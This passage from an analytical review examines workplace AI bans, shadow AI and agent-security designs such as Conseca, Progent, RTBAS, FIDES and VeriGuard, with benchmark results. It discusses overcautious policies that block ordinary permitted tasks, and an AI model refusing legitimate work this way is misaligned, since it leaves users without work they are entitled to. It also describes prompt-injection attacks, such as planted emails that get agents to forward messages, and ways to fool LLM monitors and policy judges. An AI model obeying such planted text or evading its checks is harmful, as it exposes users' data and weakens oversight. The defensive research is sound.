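Agents could make evasion more serious, because they leave more behind than chatbots do. An unapproved agent might write a script, schedule it to run every night and connect itself to a new tool without the company's knowledge. In Canale and Soulis's simple model of this process, unapproved software grows exponentially once agents create it faster than the company removes it. They stress that the model is not a measurement. A ban could slow this growth by reducing the number of agents, or speed it up by giving employees a reason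 to hide them, so the model doesn't settle whether banning agents helps.

### When evasion outweighs protection

A ban can reduce risk even if many people ignore it. Suppose 100 employees would use an AI tool if their company approved it. If the company bans AI, 40 of them use it secretly through personal accounts and the other 60 do not use it. If a secret user is as risky as an approved one, the ban cuts expected harm by 60%. The ban makes the company less secure only if each secret user is more than two and a half times as risky. In general, if a share *e* of users evades a ban, the ban increases expected harm only when each evader is more than 1/*e* times as risky as an approved user.

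Interviews show that many people work around rules that block their work. Surveys show that many employees use AI against policy, but not what share of people under a ban evade it. Evasion may leave an organisation worse off than a looser rule would, but this is an inference, because it depends on how risky the evaders are.

People who evade restrictions may pose more risk. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which reviews industry surveys, describes employees doing ordinary tasks, such as drafting documents and reviewing code, with consumer tools and personal accounts that employers are less able to see or audit. An employee hiding a tool may also hesitate to report that it has leaked something.

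IBM found that breaches cost organisations with high levels of shadow AI $670,000 more on average, as Canale and Soulis note. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of restrictions that push people to evade them, because those organisations may have had weaker security in other ways, and many of them may not have banned anything.

A ban that lowers risk may still do more harm through lost work than it prevents. That would be a good reason to drop the ban, but it wouldn't mean the ban had defeated itself. Evasion reduces a ban's benefit, but it also weakens the objection about lost work, because employees who secretly keep using AI don't lose the ten minutes a day.

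Employers can also reduce the share of people who evade a rule. Developers reportedly disable protections whose policies are too narrow, but they can do so only if they control the settings. If an administrator runs the agent's sandbox on a company server, the developer has to ask for a change. Kirlappos and colleagues concede that hard technical controls may prevent workarounds, but they expect such controls to cause resentment and make employees more resistant to later rules. Such controls also don't stop people from using other tools. A security researcher whose request one model refuses can try another with weaker safeguards.

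Finding unapproved agents on employees' laptops is harder than controlling approved ones. On its network, a company may see only an encrypted connection to a service that many harmless programs also use, and it sees nothing if the model runs on the laptop. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on one workstation with 12 simulated agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. For comparison, they tested two simple rules that looked only at behaviour, such as whether a program stays connected to a remote service and runs commands. Both rules also flagged every harmless program that behaved like an agent.

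Their own detector avoided those false positives by also identifying the service at the other end of the connection. It found every agent in most of the runs, but in only about one scan out of three did it catch an agent that connected intermittently. It also missed agents that ran very briefly or inside a Linux environment on the same computer. Employees could therefore hide an agent in several ways.

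A company can avoid some of this difficulty by controlling access to the data itself. If its customer database accepts connections only from approved agents, an unapproved agent can't connect directly, whether it runs on an office computer or a personal laptop. An employee with legitimate access could still copy a customer's record into a chatbot by hand, but copying thousands of records that way would take far more effort.

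## The case for graded responses instead of a single default

Both sides of the argument so far treat the choice as either blocking an action or allowing it. A third position is that a system can respond to uncertainty by blocking the action, narrowing it, delaying it, asking about it or containing its effects.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that fixed rules restrict too much in some situations and allow too much in others. For example, deleting emails may be what the user wants if the emails are junk, but may destroy evidence if they concern a dispute. A fixed ban on deletion would protect the evidence but also prevent the agent from clearing junk.

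### One request and six possible responses

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "send the report to the team". Her address book has two lists with "team" in the name, and no rule determines which one she means. One list contains six colleagues, and the other adds four people at a client company, who should not see the cost figures in the report.

| Response | What the agent does | Main weakness |
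|---|---|---|
| Allow | Picks the likelier list and sends the report | A wrong guess gives the client the cost figures |
| Block | Refuses and explains why | Nobody gets the report, although six people are on both lists |
| Narrow | Sends it only to the six people on both lists | The client misses out if the manager meant to include it |
| Delay | Schedules the email for ten minutes later and notifies her | It helps only if she reads the notice in time |
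| Ask | Asks her which list she means | She must be available, and the agent must notice the second list |
| Contain | Writes a draft that it has no power to send | She has to check and send the email herself |

Narrowing the recipient list works well here because one list contains the other. The six colleagues should get the report under either reading of the request, and the manager can forward it to the client later. If the two lists had nobody in common, narrowing would leave no recipients and the agent would have to ask. The agent could also combine the two responses by sending the report to the six immediately and asking about the other four.

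Some systems already grade their responses in a simple way. ContextCov, for instance, blocks some violations but only warns when checking a rule takes judgement. Narrowing an action automatically is harder, because the software has to work out what the task requires.

### Policies written for one task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes a new policy for each request. An LLM separate from the agent receives the user's task, the documentation for the agent's tools and some trusted context, meaning information that the developer believes an attacker can't alter. In the prototype, this context included the date, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. The LLM then writes a policy that states which tools the agent may use, with which arguments, and why.

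Ordinary code, not an LLM, enforces the policy by checking each proposed action against it and either running the action or blocking it. After a block, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else. An instruction planted in an email can't change the policy, because the LLM that writes the policy never reads the email.

In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The policy includes these two entries, with the conditions put into words:

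| Tool | Allowed? | Conditions | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| send_email | Yes | The sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address and the subject contains "urgent" | Urgent emails need a reply, and the recipient must be on the work email list |
| delete_email | No | None | The task doesn't involve deleting emails |

This short policy has flaws. The stated reason limits recipients to people on the work email list, but the condition accepts any address at work.com. The condition on the subject would block a reply with the subject "Re: server down", even if the original email was urgent. Conseca relies on experts to check that the reasons match the conditions, and a developer can also have users approve each policy before the agent starts.

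Conseca could handle the manager's request by allowing emails only to the addresses on one list. However, the LLM would have to guess which list the manager meant from the same ambiguous sentence that the agent received, and the code would then enforce that guess every time.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 tasks involving files and email, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. Across five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 under a fixed permissive policy that banned only deletion. It completed none under a fixed restrictive policy that banned every action that changed anything. All 20 tasks required the agent to change something, so this last result is weak evidence about restrictive policies in general.

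The security evidence comes from a single planted email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With no policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian present these results as preliminary.

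That exception is part of a wider problem. If a user asks an agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the right policy depends on the email, which Conseca's policy writer can't read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles such tasks by changing the policy as the agent works.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. Progent's first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service, so an LLM proposes a wider policy that lets the agent read emails and post messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the LLM proposes narrowing the policy to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which could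 lead the LLM to propose allowing that too.

Progent applies a policy change immediately if it only narrows the agent's permissions, and treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval. Let *A(P)* be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Replacing *P* with *P′* is a narrowing if *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, meaning that *P′* allows nothing that *P* blocked. An SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks for calls that only *P′* would allow. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if a planted instruction fools the LLM.

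Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle banking, travel, chat and office work, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that Progent maintained utility on both, but they plot the utility scores without giving exact figures.

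The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so these attack figures don't measure the benefit of requiring approval. On AgentDojo, the first policy cut the attack success rate to 2.5% without any updates. Most of the protection therefore came from the LLM's initial judgement of what the task needed. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

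The initial judgement was probably easier than it would be for the manager's request because, as Shi and colleagues note, many AgentDojo tasks state their goals clearly. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. For example, if a user asks an agent to book a hotel, a planted review could lead it to book the attacker's hotel, which the policy would allow.

### When to ask the user

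Asking the manager can settle which list she means, which no generated policy can do reliably. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much such questions help coding agents. They had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each of 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Agents worked under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and the chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full report and some extra notes.

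Agents that asked questions fixed up to 74% more bugs than agents working from the summary alone. A gain that large would take a model from fixing 20% of the bugs to about 35%. Agents that asked still did worse than agents given the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its full-report performance, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

However, the prompt in this experiment required the agents to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed full reports with vague summaries and left the agents to decide whether to ask. When told to ask only if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the vague summaries. With stronger encouragement, it asked nothing about 18% of them and asked needless questions about only 3% of the full reports. Other models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions, and Llama 3.1 70B, under the strongest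 encouragement, asked needless questions about 93% of the full reports.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting missing information. Researchers are also studying which questions agents should ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026), for example, measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

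The experiment probably overstates how much asking helps in everyday work. The simulated user was always available, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been more cooperative than a real person. The summaries also left out more technical detail than naturally vague bug reports do. The study measured bugs fixed, so it doesn't show how often a question would prevent a leak or a deletion.

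An agent that overlooks the second list won't ask about it, so a developer may prefer to have ordinary code decide when a question is needed. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that do this. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response, which can be to ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a different action or make the agent re-examine its plan. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The user may know other people called Bob, so the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. A similar rule could require a question whenever two address lists match a request.

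*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the information behind an action to determine when to ask the user, instead of relying on rules for particular ambiguities. The developer first labels text by whether outsiders could have written it and whether it is private. Before each step, a screener estimates which pieces of text the agent needs. The screener is either a second LLM or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the text influences a model's output.

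If the agent needs only trusted text, RTBAS hides the rest so that planted instructions can't influence the next action, which then runs without confirmation. The user has to confirm any sensitive action, such as sending money, that depends on text from outside, and any sharing of private information that the policy doesn't already permit.

Both of the manager's address lists are trustworthy, so the check for outside influence wouldn't flag the ambiguity over which one she means. The privacy check could catch the problem, but only if somebody had labelled the cost figures as private. Risk-based confirmation can therefore miss an ordinary misunderstanding with no attacker involved.

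Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated their security policy, with a 2% loss of utility. The detailed results put the loss at less than 1% with the LLM screener and 3% with the attention screener. These losses were measured while the agent was under attack. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, which are better estimates for ordinary use. Utility fell most on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, because many required the agent to act on text from untrusted websites. Only 22% of these tasks succeeded with the LLM screener, and 33% with the attention screener.

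In the AgentDojo test, RTBAS skipped every suspicious action instead of asking a user to confirm it, so the test measured selective blocking. Real users could have allowed some legitimate tasks to continue, but they might also have approved some attacks.

A separate privacy test with 37 tasks gives some idea of how many questions this approach could avoid. A system that asked about every action while private data was present asked needlessly in 11 tasks. RTBAS did so in three with the LLM screener and six with the attention screener. With either screener, it failed to ask in four tasks where it should have. Zhong and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't endanger security, because RTBAS hides the data that the screener overlooks. The agent may then fail the task because it lacks information.

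### Containment and strict modes

Containment lets the agent act freely inside a sandbox and restricts only what leaves it, so nobody has to judge every action. In the earlier example of the untidy project folder, the developer could give the agent a copy to work on. The agent could delete "results-old" from the copy without harming the original, and the developer would review the changes before applying them.

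The boundary has to match the harm. Codex's default sandbox, for instance, wouldn't save the original "results-old", which lies inside the workspace.

Containment can work on a large scale, as it does in web browsers, which constantly run code from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues describe restrictions that make this tolerable, such as isolating outside content within a page and limiting which of the page's data a script may read. They point out that agents have no equally reliable way to confine an instruction found in a document. A sandbox can limit what an agent does after reading a planted instruction, but it doesn't stop the agent from following it.

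Containment is also less useful when the purpose of a task is to send something out. An agent can prepare the manager's email in a sandbox, but sending the report still requires deciding which list to use. Approved work can also carry harm out of the sandbox. If an attacker persuades a coding agent to add a security flaw, the flaw does no damage in the sandbox but may once the developer accepts the code.

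Some systems offer strict modes, which users can turn on when they face more risk than usual. Progent can be set to refuse every expansion of an agent's permissions or to have a person review each one. Refusing every expansion gave the best security of its automatic settings. Claude Code also has an option to approve most actions by hand. Because these modes are optional, other users avoid the lost tasks and extra approvals.

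However, an optional mode protects only people who realise they need it. The manager has no reason to turn one on before sending a routine report. Her choice also affects the client and her employer, who have no say in it. An organisation can address this by making some restrictions compulsory. Progent supports fixed policies that take priority over the one generated for the task, so an employer could forbid emailing cost figures to outside addresses, whatever the user or the LLM decides.

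### Missing rules, compromised judges and cases nobody can grade

Critics of graded responses point out that LLMs often write incomplete policies. The AgentSpec study's recall of 70.96%, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun cite as evidence, doesn't support a precise conclusion about agent security. The figure comes from rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for robots doing household tasks, and it is unclear what it measures, because the study also reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases and calls this precision, when it is usually called recall.

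The study's results for coding agents are easier to interpret. Rules written by o1 caught 87.26% of the risky code, so they missed about one case in eight. Some rules followed the prompt's examples too closely. For instance, when asked to protect important configuration files, the model might cover only the files named in the examples.

Vague instructions could also make the rules too strict. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave the model the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a houseplant. A graded system can thus end up with a blanket ban because an LLM resolved an ambiguity badly.

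The harm from a missing rule depends on what the system does when no rule applies. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, so a missing rule lets the action through. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so a missing permission makes a task fail but doesn't expose data. Neither design corrects a rule that is too broad, such as Conseca's condition that accepted every address at work.com.

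Another objection is that attackers can target the model that does the grading. Wang and colleagues warn that text that can mislead an agent may also mislead an LLM that supervises it. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can exploit those failures. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

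Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the judging model reads and what it can change. Conseca's policy writer receives only trusted context. In Progent, an LLM decides whether to update the agent's permissions without seeing the latest tool result, then drafts any update with that result in view. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's updates for relying on prompt engineering and recommends having a separate model review them in isolation. Progent's solver partly addresses this criticism because it identifies every expansion of permissions, regardless of what the LLM has read. But if the user approves all expansions automatically, a compromised LLM can still widen the agent's permissions.

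Wang and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 production systems they examined used an LLM to check actions against the user's stated intent. They take this as a sign that developers don't consider such checks reliable enough. In August, Anthropic decided to let a classifier review actions by default in Claude Code. This suggests that at least one company is now willing to rely on a model for much of this checking, but it doesn't show that the model resists attacks.

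A graded system still needs a default for cases it can't grade. Conseca and Progent block whatever their policies don't allow, and RTBAS doesn't run a suspicious action unless it receives confirmation. All three keep a restrictive default but reduce the number of cases that reach it.

Asking also fails if nobody answers. If the manager is on a flight when the agent asks which list she means, it can wait, send the report to the six colleagues or abandon the task. Sending it to the six is probably best if the report is due that afternoon, but the agent should wait if the report concerns redundancies among them. Someone who knows what is in the report has to choose between these options before she boards.

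## How many tasks agents lose under restrictive policies

Researchers disagree about how many legitimate tasks agents lose under restrictive policies. In some tests, an agent lost nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while in others it completed as many as it did without the policy, or slightly more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the policies restrict and what the agent can do after a block.

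### How AgentDojo measures the loss

Many of the figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark also used to test Progent and RTBAS. It has four simulated environments with a total of 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. It also has 27 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

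Ordinary code determines whether the agent succeeded by checking its answer and comparing the simulated accounts before and after the task. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM judge because a planted instruction might manipulate it too.

The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

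Benign utility is the best guide to how many tasks an agent loses to a policy in ordinary use, because utility under attack combines the tasks lost to blocking with the tasks saved by stopping attacks. Suppose an unprotected agent completes 70% of its tasks normally and 50% under attack, because planted instructions distract it. A policy that stops every attack but also blocks some legitimate steps might bring both figures to 55%. That policy would raise utility under attack by five percentage points while lowering benign utility by fifteen.

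### Why a policy blocks harmless steps

Some policies allow or block an action based on where the information behind it came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending money, ordinary code checks the labels on everything the agent's main LLM has read and blocks the action if any of it is untrusted.

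On its own, this rule would stop an agent from doing anything consequential after reading one outside email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main LLM by storing it in a variable and showing the LLM only the variable's name. The main LLM can pass the variable to a tool, or use a second, "quarantined" LLM to extract something from it. The quarantined LLM has no tools, so an instruction planted in the text can't make it act.

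In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack and says that her email address is on her website. The agent can have the quarantined LLM copy the address from the page into a new variable, then pass that variable to the invitation tool. The main LLM never reads the page. (A tampered page could still supply the wrong address. A policy could prevent this by requiring the address itself to be trusted, but it would then block the invitation.)

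Costa and colleagues call a task like this data-independent, because one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turns out to be. A task is data-dependent if different data would require different actions. For example, suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a list of ten chores that a colleague has emailed:

1. The agent finds the email. FIDES labels the text untrusted, because anyone can send an email, and hides it in a variable.
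2. The main LLM can't tell which tools the chores require, so it opens the variable and reads the list.
3. Everything the LLM has read now counts as untrusted, because it includes the email.
4. The agent tries to book a meeting room, which is the first chore. The policy requires a trusted context for bookings, so the code blocks it.
5. The code blocks the other nine chores for the same reason if they are also consequential.

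The list may be harmless, but the code checks only labels, so it blocks the same actions whether or not one of the chores is a planted instruction. This also makes the check hard to fool, because no wording in the email can change the label.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a stricter design in which the agent's plan can't depend on what its tools return. Under FIDES, the agent can at least read the list and report back, but it needs approval to act on the list.

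The tasks these policies obstruct may also be the most dangerous to leave unprotected. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks to test defences, grouped tasks by how much the user leaves the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks on banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

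### Losses by model

Kolluri and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on the AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The table shows the average share of tasks completed over five runs. "Labels only" means the code checks labels but doesn't hide untrusted text.

| Model | No policy | Labels only, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 38.4% | 50.3% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 35.5% | 50.1% |
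| o4-mini | 70.1% | 42.5% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 43.4% | 57.1% |

Labels alone reduced task completion by 27 to 34 percentage points. Hiding untrusted text recovered much of this loss, but FIDES still reduced it by 12 to 22 points. Kolluri and colleagues say that earlier studies of FIDES and CaMeL found losses of up to 30%. In their own results for GPT-4o, FIDES lost 30% of the tasks that the unprotected agent completed.

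These figures may somewhat overstate the loss. When an action broke the policy, the researchers let it proceed as if a person had approved it, then counted the task as one that needed approval. If the action had been blocked, the agent might sometimes have found a permitted way to finish the task.

Costa and colleagues report a more favourable result, in which FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. Because the basic agent also had to obey the policy, this shows that hiding untrusted text helps agents complete more tasks under a strict policy. It does not show that they complete as many as they would without the policy.

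Part of the loss comes from the complexity of FIDES rather than from blocked actions. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed only 56.3% of tasks even when the researchers assumed that a person approved everything, so most of its 22-point loss did not come from blocked actions. The model apparently struggled to work with hidden variables. With every approval granted, GPT-5 completed 78.9% of tasks under FIDES, more than it did with no policy. Its loss without approvals therefore came from the policy, which can block the same actions even when the model is more capable.

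GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and unprotected agents have since improved. In *AutoDojo*, the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of tasks when there were no attacks or defences. Adding PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, reduced this to 54.4%. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but attacks that *AutoDojo* generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter in place. PIGuard lacks the guarantees of a deterministic policy, yet it reduced task completion more in this test than FIDES did in any of Kolluri and colleagues' tests.

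AgentDojo may also understate losses in everyday work. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the newer AgentDyn benchmark puts more emphasis on long workflows and helpful third-party instructions. An agent following a project's setup guide needs such instructions, and a policy that treats all outside text as untrusted would obstruct the agent.

### Counting approvals instead of lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues argue that, in practice, people don't let unprotected agents act freely. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files by itself but requires approval for its other tool calls. They therefore object to comparing a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that acts without restrictions. On this view, a policy's main benefit is identifying which actions are safe enough to skip approval.

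They propose two measures. HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that an agent completes. TCR@k is the task completion rate when each task may use at most *k* approvals. If *n* is the number of tasks, *C* the set of completed tasks and *vᵢ* the number of actions in task *i* that need approval, then:

- HITL load = the sum of *vᵢ* over all tasks in *C*
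- TCR@k = (number of tasks in *C* with *vᵢ* ≤ *k*) / *n*

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Actions needing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a report | Yes | 0 |
| Invite a colleague to a meeting | Yes | 1 |
| Carry out three emailed chores | Yes | 3 |
| Book a trip | No | 6 |

The HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, because the agent completes only the summary without help. TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%. The six requests from the failed booking don't count, because Kolluri and colleagues expect a user to notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. An agent that fails often can therefore have a low HITL load, so the load should be read together with the completion rate.

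They then built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia tells the main LLM what the policy is and which data is untrusted, and makes it plan its next steps before it opens a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trustworthy. For the emailed list of ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

The next table gives TCR@0, with the HITL load in brackets. The ordinary agent has no labels and needs approval for every consequential action.

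| Model | Ordinary agent | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% (59.4) | 50.3% (7.8) | 42.5% (23.8) |
| o3-mini | 24.3% (48.2) | 50.1% (18.8) | 59.1% (16.4) |
| o4-mini | 32.8% (48.6) | 53.2% (36.8) | 59.4% (19.2) |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% (52.0) | 57.1% (41.3) | 72.7% (7.3) |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals, about the same as the 72.3% that the unprotected agent completed with no restrictions. The agent knew the policy and planned its steps to fit it, so the policy didn't have to be loosened. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES on both measures, so the approach seems to need a model that can plan well. With GPT-4o, an average task also cost roughly four to ten times as much as with labels alone, although that was still only four to six cents.

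The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit while attackers plant instructions in posts and issues. The ordinary agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, depending on the model and site, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. Prudentia completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the eighth.

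But WASP is an easy case for this kind of policy. Its only legitimate tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, so the agent never has to read the untrusted text. The higher completion rates also come from tests under attack, and the attacks often distracted the ordinary agent.

Kolluri and colleagues' argument about the baseline is good if the alternative is approval for every consequential action. It is weaker for products that already run most actions without asking, as Claude Code does in auto mode, because their users would experience each new approval as an added interruption. Endorsement also shifts risk to the user. If one of the ten chores is a planted instruction, endorsing the whole email lets the agent carry it out. The researchers assume that users would spot it, which is optimistic given approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts.

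### What the agent does after a block

How a system responds to a violation can matter as much as how strict its policy is. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compares several responses. Its system uses an LLM to turn a security request into code, tests the code, and uses a program verifier to check it against formal constraints. The code then checks each action the agent proposes.

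The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash on ASB, the benchmark on which Progent was also tested, and attacked the agent in every task. They averaged the results over four kinds of attack:

| Response to a violation | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 38.1% | 0% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 44.6% | 0% |
| Explain the violation and let the agent replan | 62.1% | 11.9% |
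| Stop the tool call, explain and let the agent replan | 63.3% | 0% |

The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for the last response, 63.6% of tasks completed and 0.1% of attacks succeeding. Either way, blocking with an explanation let the agent complete about as many tasks as an undefended agent that nobody attacked, which completed 61.7%. An explanation without a block was unsafe because the agent could ignore it. Blocks without an explanation were safe but barely changed how many tasks the agent completed under attack. It completed 42.1% with no defence, slightly fewer when the system blocked the whole action, and slightly more when the system stopped only the tool call.

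Explaining why a tool call was stopped raised task completion by nineteen percentage points on average, but much of that gain came from direct prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction is part of the prompt itself. There, the agent completed 0.3% of tasks when the system stopped only the tool call and 50.5% when it also explained why. Across the other three kinds of attack, which are the most relevant to agents, explanations raised average completion by eight points, from 59.4% to 67.5%.

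Every test included an attack, so a system that detected the attack and ended the task could only score 0%. If attackers targeted one task in a hundred, the agent would lose about 1% of its tasks this way, plus any the system ended by mistake. The comparison doesn't measure those mistakes, because it has no unattacked tasks with the defence switched on.

Miculicich and colleagues do report false positives on another benchmark, Mind2Web-SC, which tests rules about what particular users may do on websites. With GPT-4.1, VeriGuard blocked 100% of violations (its recall), and 91.2% of its blocks were violations (its precision), so about one block in eleven stopped something permitted. A rival system, AGrail, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 99%.

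The researchers argue that recall matters more than precision for security, and that preventing every illicit action justifies losing some precision. This is reasonable if violations are common or very harmful. But precision depends on how common violations are, and benchmarks contain far more of them than ordinary work does. Suppose a checker catches every violation and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted actions. If half of 1,000 actions are violations, it makes 25 wrong blocks and 500 right ones. If only one action in 1,000 is a violation, it makes about 50 wrong blocks and one right one. Precision may therefore fall much further in ordinary use than benchmark results suggest.

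### A policy that would have blocked nearly every write

The highest block rates come from a study of medical agents. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used LLMs to translate written rules into Cedar, a language for access policies. They applied their policy to recorded runs of MedAgentBench, in which agents look up patient records, record observations and order medication. They work at Sondera, which released the software that enforces the policies.

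The benchmark didn't include a safety policy, so Hong, She and colleagues (2026) created the rules for *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They had GPT-5.2 draft 50 rules and derived another 38 from an automated analysis of possible hazards. No hospital wrote or reviewed them.

Mondl and colleagues counted how many runs contained at least one action that their Cedar policy would have blocked. In the ordinary tasks, where nobody was trying to manipulate the agent, the policy would have interrupted nearly every run that tried to write to a record:

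| Agent's tools in the recorded run | Runs with a write | Of these, runs the policy would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Tools built for the task | 84 | 79 |
| The same tools with Hong and colleagues' guardrails | 86 | 85 |

In the tests where a user tried to manipulate the agent, the policy would have blocked all 99 runs that included a write. It would therefore have treated ordinary and malicious writes almost identically.

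That doesn't prove the blocks on ordinary tasks were false positives. Two of the rules that applied most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before writing anything. An agent that skipped this step broke the policy, even if its entry was medically correct. In a live system, it could have asked for confirmation after the block and tried again. A recorded agent can't respond, so the replay shows where the policy would have intervened but not how many tasks would have failed. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured how much of the written policy their code enforces, not utility.

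Some of the blocks may still have been wrong. The written rule lets the agent identify the patient by name and date of birth, but a comment in the code describes a check for the record number and date of birth. If the code follows the comment, it could block an agent that obeyed the rule. Hong and colleagues' software also checked the database to confirm that a patient existed. The replay had no database, so Mondl and colleagues instead required the agent to have looked up the patient earlier in the run. This requirement applied 175 times, and it could block an entry for a real patient whom the agent hadn't looked up.

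Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that people in high-stakes settings tend to write overly restrictive policies, and that developers disable the protections entirely if the policies make the agent much less useful. Critics of strict rules predict this self-defeating pattern. The paper doesn't say how many developers did this, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people with a commercial interest in selling such protections.

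### Guardrails without a measured loss

Hong and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion using the same medical benchmark and the same 88 rules. They wrote guardrails by hand, as ordinary code in the agents' tools, and ran the agents live with and without the guardrails. They did the same on two other benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a voice assistant in a car.

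| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a rule violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails eliminated violations of the rules they enforced, because the code rejects any tool call that breaks one. Task completion rose in every row. The increases were statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical agent, but not for the airline. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so GPT-5's gain is a single task. The researchers acknowledge that their tests may detect only large effects, so the airline results don't rule out a small drop in task completion.

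The difference from FIDES arises partly because Hong and colleagues' rules mostly concern the action itself. For example, one rule prevents the airline's agent from cancelling a ticket if the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The code can check this by looking up the flight, so it rarely blocks a cancellation that would have been fine. FIDES checks whether outsiders could have influenced the agent, and it has to block a harmless task when it can't rule that out.

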